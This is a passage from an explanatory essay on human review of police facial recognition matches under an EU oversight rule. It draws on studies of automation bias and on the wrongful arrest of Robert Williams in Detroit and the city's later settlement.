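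Those partners discussed their answers, which Article 14(5) seems to discourage. *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification* (Jeckeln, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the discussion mattered by comparing pairs who worked together with the averaged ratings of two people who had never spoken. Both kinds of pair were more accurate than individuals, and neither was more accurate than the other. This supports keeping the reviewers apart, since doing so doesn't reduce accuracy and prevents them from talking each other into a mistake.

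Unlike those two experiments, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested the effect of telling people what a machine had decided. The 376 volunteers rated how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some also saw a label with an earlier decision, "same" or "different", supposedly made by a computer or another person. The label moved ratings towards that decision, whichever source it named.

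The volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but the label had changed how similar two faces had to look for them to call it a match. Hiding the label would therefore remove the bias, while telling reviewers to look harder probably would not, because they were already looking.

Seeing the same label would bias both reviewers in the same direction, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Close lookalikes would also tend to fool both. Suppose each reviewer would accept 30 of 100 wrong matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, 9 wrong matches would get past both reviewers. If half the matches were close lookalikes that each reviewer accepts 50% of the time, and the rest were easier ones that each accepts 10% of the time, 13 would get past both. In either case, requiring a second reviewer cuts the number of false matches by more than half, so the rule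 is worth having even when the checks are imperfect.

People also overrule the software when it is right. *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which people saw the decisions of a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. This help made them more accurate than they were alone, but never as accurate as the system by itself. They often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that people usually find easy, and they rejected many of its correct answers.

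These results don't show that police should drop human review, since the experiments compared pairs of photographs, and a search through millions of faces produces harder cases. But they do suggest that human judgment is most useful before the machine's answer has influenced it. In a 2018 study of forensic examiners by Phillips, Yates and colleagues, combining one examiner's independent ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. A deployer could apply this by recording each reviewer's rating before revealing the software's score.

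### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police had a dim image of him from the store's security camera. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Kashmir Hill described the case that June in her New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*.

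The software did not order the arrest. At least three people handled its proposal first:

- An image examiner at the Michigan State Police ran the search, found Williams's driver's license photo among the candidates and sent it to Detroit as an investigative lead. The report warned that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.
- A Detroit detective put the photo into a lineup with pictures of five other men.
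- A security contractor who worked for the store picked Williams from the lineup. The contractor had not seen the theft, only the footage.

When detectives questioned Williams, he held the store's image beside his own face and told them it wasn't him. One detective said the computer must have got it wrong. But the report had correctly described the match as only a lead, and people had treated it as an identification.

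The lineup was a poor test of the examiner's lead, even though the examiner and the contractor could look like two separate confirmations on paper. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the image, so someone comparing that image with six photographs was likely to pick him, guilty or not. A witness who had met the thief might have remembered something the camera missed, but the contractor could only repeat the software's comparison, with less training than the examiner.

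The competence requirement would have been the most useful part of Article 14(5) in this case. The contractor would not have qualified, so the police would have needed another trained examiner to compare the photographs before they acted. An examiner who did not know the software's answer might have noticed the differences that Williams pointed out, or concluded that the image was too poor to identify anyone. The authority requirement would also have helped, provided the examiner could stop the arrest rather than only attach a warning.

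Adding another person would have helped less. A second examiner who received the same dim image with Williams's name attached could easily have agreed with the first. Even two excellent examiners can establish only that two faces look alike, and some strangers look alike. Evidence of where Williams was could have settled the question without a face comparison. He had posted a video online while driving home from work at about the time of the theft, but the police did not check his whereabouts before arresting him.

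Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 by paying $300,000 and adopting new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face recognition result, or on a lineup that directly follows one. Before they put a person found by the software into a lineup, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime. This requirement addresses the main fault in the case more directly than a second examiner would, because the additional evidence doesn't depend on the face in the image.

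The same search by an EU police force would count as remote biometric identification, since the store's image closely resembles the burglary example in the draft guidelines. If national law exempted the police from the two-person rule as disproportionate, one examiner could lawfully confirm the match. The ban on decisions based solely on the software's output would still apply, but its value would depend on whether a court accepted a lineup like the one in Detroit as additional evidence.
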